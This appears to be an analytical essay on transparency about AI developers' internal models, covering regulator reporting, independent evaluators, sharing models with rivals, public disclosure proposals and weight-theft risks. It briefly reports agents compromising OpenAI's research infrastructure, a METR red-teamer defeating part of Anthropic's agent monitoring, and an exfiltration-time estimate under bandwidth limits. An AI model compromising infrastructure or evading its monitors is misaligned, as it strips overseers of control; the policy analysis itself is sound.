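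Industry totals would protect companies but could hide what officials most need to know. Suppose five equally large developers each use 20% of their computing to run research agents, and one of them doubles its share to 40%. The industry average rises only to 24%, the same as if all five had raised their share to 24%. Officials would need each developer's figures to see that one was moving ahead of the others.

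Charnock and colleagues suggest what developers should report about their internal models: their abilities, their uses, the safeguards around them and the rules for staff. Developers would publish a short summary and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators, every 90 days or whenever their use of the models changed significantly. To keep the burden down, they could start with four questions:

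- What worrying behaviour does the developer watch for, and how would it respond?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards are in place?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review?

The answers would help outsiders judge whether internal use was safe. None of the four questions is about how much faster research has become, although the answer to the second might reveal a large jump in ability.

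Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could not easily check such reports, but think developers have little incentive to mislead because the reports leave a written record. This seems optimistic, since the record would expose a false report only if someone later learned the truth, and a developer might avoid awkward findings by not looking for them. Letting outsiders examine the models is a better check. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. A METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and found new weaknesses.

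The example of the wartime Special Liaison Units (SLUs) supports giving this job to outsiders. They answered to London, not the general they served, so he could not overrule them to win a battle. An evaluator could be similarly independent, but only if the developer could not end the arrangement because it disliked the findings. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes a draft federal bill that would require independent third-party assessment.

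Officials may not believe a report that leaves out the evidence. Churchill's warning to Stalin, which attributed an Enigma decrypt to an agent, had this weakness. An official who reads that internal models have brought "significant gains" may likewise suspect the developer of trying to impress investors. Regular reports could earn trust over time, as American estimates eventually did with the French, because officials could compare each one with the models the developer later released. But this would not help with the first report of a sudden jump, when officials would have the least time to decide.

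Even if a regulator is well informed, legislators and voters might not be. In 1944 Marshall had a strong reason to keep Magic secret from voters, because Japan could have changed its ciphers. The case for hiding the size of a speed-up from a legislature is much weaker. The case for hiding the details of safeguards is stronger, since a thief or a misbehaving model could use them. Legislators sometimes reveal secrets, as Representative Holland did in his speech about the Japanese naval code, so they could let a small committee from both parties question the evaluators and publish its conclusions without details of the safeguards. The committee would also provide the independent check that Dewey lacked.

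### Rival developers

Under a proposal called internal model transparency, any developer that used a model internally would also have to offer it to researchers at competing companies. If Anthropic had the best model for writing code, Google DeepMind's staff could use it as well. Anthropic would then gain less advantage from automating research, and might put more effort into something else. The rule would also make it harder for one company to pull far ahead, and let rivals' safety teams look for faults that the model's owner had missed.

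The proposal's author concedes that it would probably speed up the whole field in the short term, by bringing slower companies back into the race. An example shows how much the rule would have to discourage developers to offset this. Suppose one developer does research at three times the ordinary speed and two others of the same size at 1.5 times, for a total of 6. If sharing the model brings all three up to the leader's speed, the total rises to 9. To bring it back to 6, the rule would have to discourage developers so much that the best shared model only doubled their speed. That is a lot to expect, because developers would still want better coding models to sell to customers.

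Rivals with access could also distil the model, so the rule would remove the protection a developer gets from keeping a model internal. A reluctant developer might offer a weakened version or charge a very high price. Regulators would have to prevent both, though checking access to a finished model would be easier than monitoring all of a company's research.

Britain and the United States shared their work on Enigma because they had a common enemy, and the Americans accepted British security rules in return. Competing AI companies have no such enemy and want each other's customers. The wartime agreement suggests that a developer gives up the least by sharing when the other side is about to build the same thing anyway. A developer with a lead of a few weeks would lose little under the proposal, but one with a two-year lead would lose a great deal and have the strongest reason to evade it.

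### The public

OpenAI has called for a law requiring it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. It argues that people cannot have a say in the technology unless they understand where it is going. OpenAI has said it will keep publishing without such a law, while protecting its security and proprietary information. A law would have to settle who decides what counts as proprietary, because a company could leave out its most important figures by calling them proprietary.

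OpenAI has already published some unflattering information. In September it disclosed that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which it had discovered in July, and that it had temporarily shut down a service used for training. Chan and colleagues had rated such incidents as moderately to highly sensitive. But OpenAI chose what to reveal, and readers cannot tell what it left out.

Kokotajlo wants companies to go further. Once their models reached agreed scores, companies would publish their best internal results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers closely monitored access to the models the companies were using. They would also publish their reasons for thinking the work was safe and let employees criticise those reasons openly. He thinks this could put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the companies' arguments, though he says he is not confident in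 any particular set of policies.

His organisation has since proposed something much more radical. In July it called for delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The organisation's *AI 2040 transparency plan* recommends "total research transparency", under which leading developers would publish almost all their algorithms, code and documentation. The plan assumes that the United States and China have agreed to slow down and can inspect each other's data centres.

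Developers would train new models only in special research centres. They would keep the weights and some of the training data in a database that no person could view. A second database would hold code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Members of the public could ask questions about its contents, and every answer would enter a public record. Anyone could also buy computing time at the centres and experiment on unfinished models.

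The centres would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte a second to make the weights harder to smuggle out. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so a thief would need the whole connection for about 23 days. The limit would slow a theft without preventing it, and the weights would be safe only if people could not reach them.

According to the plan, total transparency would weaken the race for better algorithms, because rivals would see each new one immediately. For example, many researchers want models to keep reasoning in words people can read, but a company may fear that a rival will gain an advantage by abandoning readable reasoning. If all research were public, the company would see the rival's attempt and could copy it if it worked. Outside experts could also check the companies' safety arguments. Today, the experts who know most about the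 latest models work for the companies that officials want to regulate.

The paper acknowledges that secret projects would learn a lot from the published research. It compares three arrangements and gives very rough estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

| Arrangement | Share of progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Developers publish almost all research | 67% |
| Researchers work inside a guarded site, which releases only approved reports | 47% |
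| Researchers can neither leave the site nor send information out | 14% |

They prefer the first because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. They acknowledge that they are not security experts, and that companies unable to hide embarrassing results might avoid safety research. They also expect the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the plan.

The proposal's main weakness is that it depends on the agreement between the United States and China. It would deal with leaks by slowing the discovery of new algorithms, which would leave less to leak. Without that slowdown, publishing everything would help every developer and state go faster, including those that published nothing themselves. A single company could adopt Kokotajlo's earlier and more modest proposals now, but not this one.

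### Theft, copying and racing

Theft is a serious danger. When Luisa Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo how plausible it was that China would steal the weights of a leading American model, he answered, "Quite plausible." But how easily a thief can take the weights depends mostly on the developer's security. An announcement might help a thief choose which company to attack, though intelligence services already watch all the leading ones. Access to the model or its methods also makes copying easier, but knowing the size of the speed-up hardly helps. The dangers of theft and copying are therefore good reasons to protect weights, algorithms and details of safeguards, but they do little to justify hiding how fast research is going.

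Racing is different because the news alone could trigger it. Charnock and colleagues warn that competitors might feel compelled to follow if a developer revealed that it had shifted a large amount of computing towards its own research. They recommend giving this information to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements. Kokotajlo used to share this worry, but now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless of what they hear. He also expects the Chinese government to find out anyway.

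He probably underestimates how much rivals could speed up their own research in response. AI companies divide their computers between customers and research, so they can speed up research by serving fewer customers. A company that raised research from 40% to 60% of its computing would have 50% more computing for research. Its directors might accept the lost income if they learned that a competitor's research had tripled in speed. Secrecy may also keep more from American rivals than from China, because American companies are unlikely to spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project.

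Publishing figures after a delay would reduce this danger, because rivals would have less reason to react to old news. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar delay for facts about how internal models relate to public ones, with regulators receiving them first and the public a little later. But the faster research gets, the more outdated delayed figures become. A developer working at three times the ordinary speed does 18 months' worth of research in six months, so a public that received figures six months late would be debating a situation that had long since changed.
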